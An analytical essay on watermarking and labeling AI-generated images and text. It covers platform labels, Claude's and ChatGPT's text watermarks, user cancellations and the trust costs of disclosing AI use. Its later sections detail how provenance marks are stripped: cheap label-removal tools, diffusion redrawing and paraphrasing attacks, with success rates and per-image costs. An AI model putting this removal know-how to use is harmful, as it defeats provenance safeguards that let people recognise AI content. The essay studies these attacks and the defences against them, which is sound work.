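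On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which people can click for more information. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) was critical of the change. Meta had illustrated the new label with pictures that looked fully AI-generated, and nobody had complained about labels on those. The article expected the system to go on "punishing" Photoshop users more than people who generated whole pictures. This is plausible, because Photoshop writes the signal into the file, while Meta has no signal to detect if a generator doesn't add one.

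The new label, "AI info", is less accusing but also less informative, because it covers both AI-generated and AI-enhanced content. In the Copenhagen experiments, an "AI-enhanced" label reduced engagement about half as much as an "AI-generated" one, so photographers would have gained from a label that distinguished the two. A photographer who still objects can strip the metadata before posting, but this may also delete the caption and copyright notice that photographers spent years asking platforms to keep. It is not known how many photographers stripped their metadata.

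### The watermark OpenAI held back

Users objected to text watermarks before one was publicly available, even though the watermarks are invisible and platforms rarely use them to label text. In August 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reported that OpenAI had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year. Staff disagreed about releasing them, which seemed responsible but might hurt the company's revenue.

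A company survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. It is hard to estimate lost business from this figure. If those users were typical in how much they used ChatGPT, total use would fall by about 3% if each cut back by a tenth, and by almost 30% if they all left. People also find it easier to say in a survey that they will change their behavior than to do so.

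Still, OpenAI had good reason to worry about going first, because a company that is the only one to add a watermark loses users to its rivals. OpenAI did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, after the EU had required both it and its competitors to mark AI-generated text.

### Why some people cancelled Claude

In the week of 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text worldwide to meet the EU's requirement that providers mark AI output. Within days, dozens of people posted on X that they were cancelling their subscriptions because of it. One user whose post appeared in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* asked why someone who wasn't an EU citizen should have their paid work watermarked.

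凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) recounts Business Insider's interviews with Claude users who objected to Anthropic's watermarking plan. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a Claude Max plan, which costs at least $100 a month. He worried that his text would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or fixed its citations, which could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, used Claude for code review and translation. He feared that clients might question who owned marked work, or that it might trigger penalties in his contracts. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, objected that Claude would mark documents he had written himself and only asked it to revise.

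The watermark reminded Santiago Rivera Martínez, who runs a digital agency, that a provider could change the rules of a tool his whole workflow depended on. His reason had little to do with being identified. A fifth person, the software engineer Stevan Bogosavljević, had already left in July over the quality of the service, and the watermark only confirmed his decision.

These users presented themselves as honest people at risk of a false accusation. But Gizmodo notes that some of the users in Business Insider's story admitted they didn't want clients or teachers who expected human work to detect their AI-generated work. Both groups want no watermark, so a count of cancellations can't distinguish between them.

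The number who left was probably small. There were dozens of posts, while Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025 and told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. Gizmodo thought the episode might be "a blip", since people often announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and some of those posting in August also blamed a newspaper article about the business past of the chief executive's wife.

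Anthropic's statement is limited evidence. The company made it within a week of the announcement, before many monthly subscribers had reached a renewal date, and described a trend without giving any numbers. Its blog post of 14 August also still described the watermark as something "future" models would have, so some people were presumably cancelling over text that was not yet watermarked. The August statements are fair evidence that there was no immediate exodus, but they don't show whether customers left over the following months.

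Some critics cared more about the prose than about being identified as AI users. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected to hiding a signal in word choice at all, and to Anthropic's description of the result as "imperceptible". The evidence, including the thumbs-up comparison on Gemini, suggests that watermarking does not reduce quality. Anthropic also reports that human raters who saw marked and unmarked answers side by side noticed no difference. The method replaces one source of randomness with another, so a writer who accepts Claude's choice between "grey" and "overcast" would be accepting a random choice without the watermark too.

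### What the mark reveals about edited work

How justified the fears about client work and academic rules are depends on who can run the detector. Anthropic includes educational organisations among those that may use it, but an ordinary client can't check a freelancer's report. For now, a student has more reason to worry than Rajtmajer does. But Anthropic plans to widen access, and the watermark stays in the text, so a client may be able to check a document written in 2026 two years later.

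They also depend on how much watermark the text contains. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves little for a detector to find, while Villarroya worried that it would leave enough to detect. Both can be right, because whether it leaves enough depends on the length of the document.

A rough calculation shows how. In the one-round version of the watermark, a word that Claude chose freely raises the expected score by about 0.16, while a word it simply copied from the user adds nothing. If Claude freely chose a share s of the words, the average therefore rises by 0.16s. Chance variation in the average of an unmarked text is about 0.5/√T for T tokens, and a detector that accepts one false alarm in a hundred needs a rise of about 2.33 times that. Setting the two equal gives the share at which the detector has roughly an even chance of finding the mark:

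s = (2.33 × 0.5) / (0.16 × √T)

| Document | Tokens | Share of words Claude must have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Short essay, about 300 words | 400 | 36% |
| Report, about 3,000 words | 4,000 | 12% |
| Thesis, about 30,000 words | 40,000 | 4% |

The real shares will differ. Most words leave less freedom of choice than the weather example, which would raise the shares, while the extra rounds of the full method add evidence, which would lower them. Anthropic also hasn't published the threshold its detector uses. Still, light edits are clearly easier to detect in a longer text. A student who asks Claude to tidy one short essay is probably safe from detection, but may not be if Claude replaces a word here and there throughout a whole thesis.

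A translation by Claude has no such protection, so Villarroya and Rajtmajer were right about translations. Rajtmajer's worry about code looks exaggerated, because Anthropic expects the watermark to appear mainly where a choice is arbitrary, as in comments. A short program with few comments would probably contain too little of the watermark to detect.

People who never used AI also risk being falsely accused of using it. OpenAI reports its detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 essays that students wrote unaided. OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web.

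### Authorship as yes or no

The most serious objection is that a watermark doesn't distinguish between different ways of using AI. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, worries that people who use AI to review their own writing, as he does, will face accusations from readers hostile to any AI use. He has little sympathy for people who are upset that they can no longer cheat. He points to the REAL Rating, a scale from one to five for how much AI went into a piece of work, as an example of the detail a watermark loses.

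*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) makes the fullest case for this objection. In one example, a research group uses a model to restructure an introduction and tighten the prose. The argument and evidence are the group's own, and a watermark on the manuscript wouldn't show that someone had checked the facts. In another, an artist generates a first concept and paints over it by hand. If the image watermark survives, a label may credit the whole work to AI, and if it doesn't, there is no record of the AI's part.

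Germani and Spitale's real-life case is *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later revealed that he had written it with ChatGPT and Claude, combining their passages with his own, and said it was impossible to tell who had written what. Germani and Spitale add that they used AI to draft and revise their own paper.

Anthropic responds that the watermark shows only how likely it is that Claude was involved at some point and doesn't establish authorship. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the same distinction in its title. Germani and Spitale partly agree. They think watermarks are suitable for detecting bots and spam, and their criticism is of the "AI-generated" labels that people derive from the marks.

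That answer is correct, but whoever reads the result still has to decide what to do with it. For a teacher who learns that Claude was "likely involved" in an essay, the strength of the signal is not much help. A high score may mean that Claude wrote everything, or that the document is long and Claude edited it moderately. The signal also doesn't weaken in proportion to a person's edits. According to OpenAI's figures, changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17%, even though the model wrote the other three quarters.

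Defenders of the watermark can also overstate how well it shows whose thinking a text reflects. Claude's translation of an essay that a person thought through alone is fully marked, while an essay that a person wrote in their own words from Claude's outline has no mark. Aadit Sheth, who co-founded a communications company, argued on X that audiences should be able to tell whether a text reflects someone's own thinking, and saw watermarks as one way to do this.

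The comparison with older tools is the weakest part of Germani and Spitale's argument. They note that nobody labels a historian's prose because a copy-editor improved it, or a document because someone typed it in Word. But Word doesn't write paragraphs of argument, and they concede that generative tools work on a new scale. Most readers would want to know which kind of help a writer had. Even a mark that shows only that AI was involved gives an editor a reason to ask how it was used, and the writer can then explain.

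So the objection is strong against punishing someone because of a detector's result, but fairly weak against the watermark itself. Search Engine Journal notes that text a model has only edited can carry a mark even when its publisher has no legal duty to label it, and that any policy treating a detected mark as proof of AI authorship will get such cases wrong. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a university commentary in Monash Lens, supports the marking but warns of a risk in introducing it before people share an understanding of what AI use means.

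### The price of admitting it

Germani and Spitale would like writers to explain how they used AI, but experiments suggest why many would rather not. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments covering supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and creative workers. People who disclosed using AI consistently earned less trust than people who didn't. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the loss. Participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but disclosure still reduced their trust.

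*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on AI use at work, with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and others did judge AI users that way. The penalty also appeared in judgements of job candidates. Users therefore have reason to fear what clients and colleagues will think, although strangers in an experiment may judge more harshly than a long-standing client would.

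Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves. A watermark detector is that kind of third party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client's trust in a consultant falls by 10 points if the consultant admits using AI and by 15 if the consultant is exposed. Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Few consultants face a risk that high while clients can't run the detector, so hidden watermarks currently give them little reason to be open. If detectors became common and accurate, consultants would lose less trust by admitting it, given the same numbers.

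Where a course forbids AI, a student who admits using it can face a misconduct case as well as a teacher's disappointment, and so risks much more by being honest than an employee does. Where the rules allow AI for proofreading, the student is better off telling the teacher in advance, so that a provenance signal found later is no surprise.

### Switching to a model without a mark

Someone who doesn't want a watermark can use a model that adds none. Villarroya said he was moving to Cursor and Grok 4.6 for coding, and Rajtmajer took the watermark as a signal to look at Chinese providers. *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (Shah, 2026) also reports that former subscribers moved to services that don't mark text in the same way. Others stayed and looked for a way to remove the mark, and within days developers had released tools they said could do it, according to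 *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Switching lowers q only if the new provider leaves its text unmarked, so a duty on every provider matters. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section of the EU code alongside Anthropic, and the law covers providers in the EU market whether or not they signed. Staying on an old model to avoid the watermark is also becoming harder. Axios gave 2 December 2026 as the deadline for earlier models to comply, and Anthropic had by then added the text watermark to several Claude models from before August, including Opus 4.7. If all the alternatives are marked, a customer who leaves over the watermark gives up a preferred tool and gains nothing, and the survey that worried OpenAI in 2024 would matter much less.

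The duty has a geographical gap, though. Rijo reports that OpenAI's October plan watermarks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, only for users in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on, but it is otherwise off. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company says a regional launch gives it room to learn. A consultant in Chicago who dislikes Claude's watermark can therefore switch to ChatGPT and get unwatermarked text by default.

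Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it lacks a "durable" way to limit the watermark by region. Masnick finds this hard to believe, since websites routinely restrict features by country, and OpenAI's plan suggests that he is right, at least for a company's own apps. Still, Anthropic's choice has some merit because text crosses borders easily. A press release written in Chicago may be meant for readers in Paris. But a company that marks text everywhere also takes on most of the risk of losing customers who care about being identified as AI users.

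The law can hardly ensure that text from open-weight models carries a watermark. Their developers publish the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The software adds a watermark like SynthID's as it randomly picks each word, so whoever runs the software can use ordinary random numbers instead and produce unmarked text. Germani and Spitale note that open-source models may include no watermark.

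This route takes some effort, and the best open models are weaker than the best commercial ones. The difference in quality matters for difficult research or a large programming project, but much less for correcting grammar or translating a letter, which a modest model can do well. The people with the most innocent reasons for avoiding a mark, those who only want their own writing tidied, may therefore find it easiest to avoid.

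Programs such as Pangram look for phrasing patterns that AI models share and don't need a provider's key. Axios reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's detector into its service, so a writer there who changes models to escape Claude's watermark can still be flagged as an AI user.

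## How cheap and how effective it is to remove hidden marks

People can escape a hidden mark by changing models, or by keeping their preferred tool and stripping the mark afterwards. How attractive stripping is depends on C, the cost of removal, and the prices are tiny. How well removal works differs for metadata, pixels and words.

### A jewellery shop with no jewellery

Reporters at the Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, searched a second-hand marketplace and found dozens of programs that sellers said would get AI pictures past the platforms' checks (尹, 2026, *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*). Most cost between 1 and 10 yuan, roughly 14 cents to $1.40. A social media tutorial also led the reporters to an app that looked like a teleprompter. It had many functions for hiding AI use, available only to members who paid 19.8 yuan a month (about $2.80) or 198 yuan a year. Members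 could earn cash by recruiting others.

The reporters generated several sets of pictures of handmade jewellery, bought two of the programs and joined the app. They then posed as a small craft brand, opened test accounts on several social platforms and never declared that they had used AI. When they posted the untouched pictures, every platform labelled them as AI within ten minutes. When they ran the same pictures through the tools and posted them again, none of the platforms labelled them, including one picture that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" notice.

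Within days the invented brand had a few followers and some likes and comments. One person asked how to buy the earrings, which had never been made, and another wanted to discuss a partnership.

Experts told the reporters that some tools replaced the AI entries in the metadata with false ones. Others also roughened the overly smooth texture of AI pictures to make them look more like photographs. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called this a low-level form of evasion and said that a true invisible watermark would survive it. Another expert, who was not named, said that China's mandatory labelling standard reserves a security field in the metadata. AI providers and platforms could use that field to detect tampering with the rest of the metadata.

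The labels disappeared anyway because, according to the experts, platforms mostly screen new uploads by searching the metadata for keywords. Analysing the pixels of every picture would take a huge number of servers and slow uploads. The platforms' detection models may also lag behind the tools.

The newspaper named neither the platforms nor the tools and did not say how many pictures it posted, so its test doesn't give a success rate. Some tools changed both metadata and texture, so it is hard to tell which change fooled the platforms. The claim that watermarks survived is the experts' judgement, since the reporters don't describe running a watermark detector on the processed files.

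Still, if the experts are right, the tool achieves only one of the two parts of q in the removal condition. It lowers the chance of a label today but leaves a mark in the pixels that could identify the picture later. That is enough for a jewellery seller who only wants to avoid the label, but much less useful to someone who fears an investigation. And if a platform started checking for watermarks, a seller with 300 scrubbed listings could have all of them labelled at once. China bans such tools, but they were still for sale on the marketplace in June.

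### The rush after Claude's watermark

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 set off a similar rush for text. The most popular remover came from Guillaume Meyer, the Paris-based founder of an AI tool for online shops. He built the first version in about five hours, according to Stanciuc (2026). SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that the project had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on 13 August. Six days later it had more than 14,000. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week.

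There was no proof that any of these tools worked, and nobody outside Anthropic could check because the company had not released a detector. SC Media noted that the tools often stripped metadata or hidden characters, which is much easier than changing the word choices. Anthropic says that its text watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters, so a tool that only deletes hidden characters would leave the watermark unchanged. Meyer admitted that the rewriting part of his tool did not work yet. By 19 August, Stanciuc described the tool as rewriting the text too, still without a guarantee.

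Anthropic has since opened its detector only to selected organisations, so a student who has run an essay through one of these tools can't check whether it worked, though the university may be able to.

The 14,000 stars are weak evidence of how many people removed hidden marks. A star is a bookmark, and people can add one without downloading or running the program. Journalists and researchers star projects they want to follow, and the news coverage probably caused some of the growth in those six days. The count also excludes people who used a website instead of GitHub, who may be the larger group.

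Google Trends shows relative interest, so the 60% rise in searches for "AI watermark remover" could mean a few thousand more searches or a few hundred thousand. Someone who wants a logo off a picture might also search for that phrase, and the rise came in the same week that Google made Gemini's sparkle optional. Both figures are decent evidence that people were curious about removal. Measuring removal itself would require running the detector on published texts known to have come from Claude, and nobody has released such a count.

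In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the internet law scholar Edwards (2026) thinks text watermarks are inevitably vulnerable but expects most people to leave them alone, because people who are neither technical nor criminal rarely use "dodgy off-site apps". She is probably right about most Claude users, who have little to fear from a watermark. The Chinese listings are some evidence against her view, because the products are very cheap and need no technical skill, so the sellers seem to be aiming at ordinary people. But the listings show only that there is supply, and nobody knows how many copies were sold.

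### Images: the early results

Academic researchers have tested removal more carefully. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes an early study from 2023 in which Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his coauthors evaded every watermark they tested. They also showed that an attacker could add watermarks to human-made images to trigger false alarms.

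In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, to redraw watermarked pictures. Detection of several leading watermarks fell from nearly 100% to about chance, according to *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (Fu, Carter and colleagues, 2025). The attacker needed only an image model that anyone could download, without access to the watermark's key or detector.

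Zhao and colleagues also argued that invisible watermarks are vulnerable in principle. Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing*, give a version that is fairly easy to follow. An invisible watermark has to be a small change to the picture, with a size of at most ρ. Redrawing first buries the picture in noise. If a share ᾱ of the original signal is left, the watermark's strength relative to the noise is at most proportional to

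ᾱρ² / (1 − ᾱ)

This quantity is ρ² with half the signal left, ρ²/9 with a tenth left, and ρ²/99 with a hundredth left. As ᾱ, the fraction of signal left, approaches zero, no detector can find the watermark. The model then fills in plausible detail, and nothing leads it to restore the watermark.

This result is weaker than it seems because the picture fades at the same rate as the watermark. By the time the watermark is certain to be gone, the brass lamp is gone too, and the model would draw something else. Someone who wants to keep the lamp has to stop earlier, when some of the watermark may remain, as Ni and colleagues accept. Only experiments can show whether the watermark can be removed while the lamp survives. The argument also assumes that the watermark is a small addition to the image. Some newer methods build it into the random noise that the generator starts from, so it helps shape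 the whole composition.

Fu and colleagues report that redrawing images often cut the share of hidden messages that could be read to between 0% and 5%, with little visible change. But the results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Ni and colleagues distinguish a weak attacker, who only runs the picture through an image model, from a strong one, who also has the watermark's decoder and can use it to guide the redrawing. They focus on the strong attacker, though hardly anyone who removes watermarks in practice has the provider's decoder.

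A 2025 attack from the University of Waterloo in Canada required no knowledge of the watermark. Its designers reasoned that a watermark that is both invisible and sturdy has to sit in the image's frequencies, meaning the way brightness varies across the image, so they targeted those. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack worked more than half the time across different AI models.

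### Images in 2026

In the newest results, older attacks do much worse against newer watermarks, and newer attacks do much better. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine watermarks on 100 images each. Its attacker is close to a real outsider, who doesn't know which watermark is in the picture, can't query the detector and has only a public image model. The bit figures in the table are the share of the hidden message read correctly, averaged over the eight watermarks that carry one. Guessing would get 50%.

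| Attack | Hidden bits still read correctly | Quality score (higher is better) | Time per image | SynthID images that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | | | |
| Redrawing with a compression network (2024) | 80.2% | 3.42 | Up to 1 second | 0 of 20 |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model (2024) | 78.8% | 3.78 | Up to 1 second | 20 of 20 |
| University of Waterloo attack (2025) | 91.8% | 3.02 | Over 700 seconds | 20 of 20 |
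| Cao and colleagues, slow version | 53.1% | 3.93 | 5 to 10 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Cao and colleagues, fast version | 57.1% | 3.91 | 0.5 seconds | 20 of 20 |

When Cao and colleagues tested the 2024 diffusion attack on VINE, a recent watermark trained to survive AI editing, 92% of the bits remained readable. Fu and colleagues include VINE among the watermarks that redrawing could defeat. The difference is probably due to how heavily each team redrew the images, since Cao and colleagues kept to the settings in the original papers.

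The new attack was the best overall, but not against every watermark. For one of the nine, detectors report only whether the mark is present, and they still found it in 43% of images after the slow version of the attack. An earlier method reduced that to zero, but had by far the worst quality score of the methods compared.

The SynthID column is the most worrying for Google, whose watermark is in wide commercial use. Removal worked on all twenty pictures, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%. All the pictures came from one model, Imagen 3, and the researchers checked for the watermark by asking Gemini. Anyone removing the watermark can use the same check to see whether it worked.

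Removing a watermark lowers a picture's quality, but the damage is easy to miss. In a gentler setting that still beat SynthID every time, the attacked pictures differed from the originals by an amount that works out at about 14 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The figure Ni and colleagues give for a leading watermark works out at less than 2 steps, so removal changed the picture perhaps seven or eight times as much as watermarking does. A viewer who never saw the original may not notice, and an AI-generated picture of a lamp doesn't have to match a real lamp. The damage would matter more in a picture with fine lettering or one that belongs to a matching set.

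*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 32 watermarks, 34 attacks and 2,000 source images. A watermark counted as detected only at a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked image in 10,000. The attacks ranged from ordinary JPEG compression to methods designed to erase watermarks, and no watermark withstood them all. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops. But rotating the image by an odd angle defeated many otherwise robust ones, so a designer could remove a watermark by accident when straightening a tilted image.

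Redrawing did the most damage, mainly to watermarks added after the picture was finished. Watermarks built into the generation process survived much better, and Abud and colleagues recommend them wherever a provider can use them. Cao and colleagues' attack weakens that advice, because it reduced detection of two such watermarks to roughly the level of guessing. The attack appeared in August 2026, presumably too late for the benchmark to include it.

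Abud and colleagues also found that applying the same watermarking method a second time usually erased the first mark, unless the method used a secret key. A company that adds its own watermark to every picture it handles could therefore accidentally erase someone else's.

All these tests measure whether a detector can still find the watermark. Even when it can't, forensic software may detect the processing used to remove it. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 1 of 750 test images lost its watermark, stayed faithful to the original and passed as clean.

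### Text

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, concludes that text watermarks attached to individual tokens are fragile and cites an automatic rewriting method that removed them almost 100% of the time. Watermarks attached to the meaning of whole sentences survive rewriting better but take more computing to produce. According to the survey, a watermark that survives heavy editing is also easier to forge, because a forger can change the text a good deal and keep the mark.

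None of the following experiments gave the attacker the secret key. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the attacker used only a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to paraphrase each text. Detection fell to 34.9% for text from one watermarked model and 57.0% for text from another. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), they scored 0.63 against the originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

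A stronger paraphraser removes watermarks more effectively. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarks against paraphrasing by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, and none remained reliably detectable. The detector found the paper's own watermark in fewer than one in ten paraphrased texts. Replacing words with synonyms reduced detection much less.

*Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, suggests that SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, is hard to remove. The paper's most successful attack, an older paraphrasing model, removed the watermark from only 14% of samples. Grammatical errors also increased rapidly once synonym swapping changed more than about 15% of the text.

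But the 14% depends on a very strict definition of success. An attack counted as successful only if the text's score fell below 0.5, which is about the average for unwatermarked text. Even a perfect remover would therefore have succeeded only about half the time, so 14% could mean that the paraphraser completely cleaned as many as 28% of the texts. Others may have ended up slightly above 0.5, too low for a real detector to flag. OpenAI's figure for its own watermark, 17% detection after a quarter of the words change, is a better guide to what a motivated editor can do, although it concerns a different system.

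The best evidence for the defenders is *PASA* (2026), which ties the watermark to meaning instead of exact words. After a language model swapped words in the text, the detector found 93% of marked texts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 73.5% for a well-known token-based watermark. *PASA* also held up better against paraphrasing, though the paraphraser was weaker than the one in *VOW*. These results don't settle the most important question, which is whether a meaning-based watermark would survive rewriting by a current commercial model.

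*Look It Up* (2026) assumes an attacker who may change only 10% of a text. This limit is sensible, though it may seem to favor the watermark, because someone able to rewrite much more could generate a new text without a watermark. Removing a watermark is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less effort than avoiding one. Making a watermark ten times harder to remove achieves little if a decent model that doesn't add one is readily available.

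### What it costs three kinds of people

A casual user with one picture pays about a dollar, less than the $5 in the lamp example, and spends perhaps 15 minutes on it. The picture then has a reasonable chance of avoiding a label on platforms that read only metadata, but very little protection against a watermark detector. 404 Media found that Sora's visible logo was just as easy to remove. For text, another chatbot will paraphrase a draft for free, but the user has to check the result for mistakes and may not like how it sounds. Asking the other chatbot in the first place would usually have been easier. Edwards adds that Anthropic's terms forbid users to bypass its protective measures, so a subscriber could lose an account, though she doubts that the company would sue.

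The seller with thousands of images can spread the cost. At the speeds Cao and colleagues measured on a data-centre chip, processing 5,000 pictures would take about 42 minutes with their fast version and 7 to 14 hours with their slow one. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour, an assumed price, that comes to about $1.40 for the fast version and $14 to $28 for the slow one. The Waterloo attack would take 40 days and cost about $1,940. Checking all 5,000 results at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours and cost some $210 at $15 an hour, more than the computing for either of Cao and colleagues' versions. With checking included, both versions cost less than five cents a picture.

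At that price, C is close to zero in the removal condition, and nearly all of the cost is the expected sanction, which was $20 of the $25 in the lamp example. The seller's risk grows with the number of pictures. If each one ran an independent 2% risk of getting caught and the platform closed the account the first time, the seller would have about a 50% chance of still having the account after 35 pictures. In practice the risks are probably not independent, because a check that misses one scrubbed picture is likely to miss the rest. A seller can find out whether the check catches them by testing a few on a spare account, as the Guangzhou reporters in effect did.

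The seller's main difficulty is finding a method that works on watermarks. The tools on sale for a few yuan apparently don't, and a research paper isn't a ready-made tool. That may change, because Meyer put out a first version in five hours, and sellers would need only one working image remover to reach the market.

A skilled adversary can already run the published attacks, adapt them to a particular watermark and confirm the result wherever the provider offers a public checker. For a few dozen pictures, even the 700-second method is practical. Uncertainty is the larger obstacle. A propaganda team that has removed SynthID can't be sure that Google has no other way of recognising the picture, and one that has paraphrased Claude's text can't test it against a closed detector. Such a team can also run an open model that adds no mark, so it has a reason to attack a watermark mainly when it wants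 the quality of a commercial generator or is working with a picture that someone else made.

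## Designs that weaken the motive or raise the cost of removal

If an attacker can strip a watermark for a few cents, providers and platforms can do more than strengthen it. Removal is worthwhile when qL + A > C + pS, and they can change any of those terms. Google reduced A to zero for Gemini users when it made the logo optional. Other designs raise the cost of removal (C) or the chance of getting caught (p), and some lower the loss from a label (L) or the chance that a signal leads to one (q).

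### Credentials that come back

Durable Content Credentials use a hidden watermark and a fingerprint so that a deleted credential can be recovered. A fingerprint is a short number that software computes from a picture's appearance. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it stays nearly the same after a mild crop or recompression.

C2PA has published a procedure for recovering a lost manifest. For the lamp picture, it would work like this:

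1. The generator writes the manifest, hides an identifier in the pixels, and saves a copy of the manifest in an online repository, with a fingerprint of the picture inside it.
2. The designer deletes the metadata, or a platform drops it during the upload.
3. A viewer's browser finds the watermark and reads the identifier.
4. The browser sends the identifier to the repository, which returns the manifest.
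5. The browser computes a fingerprint of the picture on screen and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they differ, someone may have copied the watermark from another picture.

Step 3 is difficult because companies use different watermarks and the browser has to know which detector to run. *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes a second watermark that identifies the type of the first. Open-source code can read this second watermark. Step 4 works only if someone saved a copy of the manifest.

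If the watermark is gone, the browser can search a database for the image's fingerprint instead. An attacker wants the image to look the same, and an image that looks the same keeps nearly the same fingerprint. But different images can also have matching fingerprints, so Young and colleagues recommend that people review the matches and advise against using them for public verification. In *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) add that false matches increase as the database grows and that storage costs may force a provider to delete old entries. Fingerprints are therefore more useful to an investigator than to a platform that labels uploads automatically.

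Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from the three methods. Only 20 justified high confidence, and in each of these either the file still has a valid manifest that matches it, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A recompressed copy fails the hash check, and Young and colleagues would not show the public a result based on it. Under that rule, recovery would fail for most pictures on social media.

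C2PA is less strict about showing recovered manifests when the hash check fails. In one of its examples, an illustrator uses AI to make a picture for a novel of a famous monument destroyed by a flood. A stranger posts a screenshot as news, and a reader's browser recovers the manifest and flags the picture as AI-generated, although a screenshot can't pass the hash check. The better rule probably depends on the claim in the credential. If the credential certifies a news photograph as authentic, a forger could alter the photograph and keep the certification, so caution is right. Showing an AI notice on a recompressed picture of a lamp carries less risk, and withholding it would give up most of the benefit of recovery.

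Recovery can also undo deletions that people made for good reasons. The documentary filmmaker who strips her name from a clip can still be identified if a watermark leads viewers to a stored copy with her name in it. A provider could avoid this by putting only the AI notice in the public repository.

Another attack keeps the watermark but replaces the manifest. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an open model, watermarked them, and signed them with manifests that described a photo edit and left out the field for AI generation, as the standard allows. Each image had a valid manifest and a detectable AI watermark that contradicted it. C2PA (2025) explains that credentials do not indicate whether the recorded history is true.

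A program that compared the two results classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped copies and simulated screenshots. The test included no deliberate attacks on the watermark, which limits what the perfect score shows. The researchers also signed with their own certificate, which a platform with a list of trusted issuers would reject. Still, the fix is simple, and Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used it.

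### What Google chose for SynthID-Image

Recovery by identifier depends on the watermark surviving. Google had used SynthID-Image on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and Gowal and colleagues explain the choices behind it. The system has two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and a decoder looks for them. Google trains the two together on roughly this problem:

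minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random everyday edit, such as a crop. ℓ penalises wrong outputs, so the decoder learns to output +1 for marked pictures and −1 for unmarked ones, even after editing. The last part keeps the visible difference d below a limit ε. Raising ε would make the watermark sturdier and leave room for more data, but people would start to notice it.

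Gowal and colleagues found that automatic quality measures missed obvious flaws, so they relied on human raters. In one study, raters looked for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without watermarks, and gave 10,000 judgements. Black-and-white pictures, logos and near-uniform images were the hardest to watermark invisibly.

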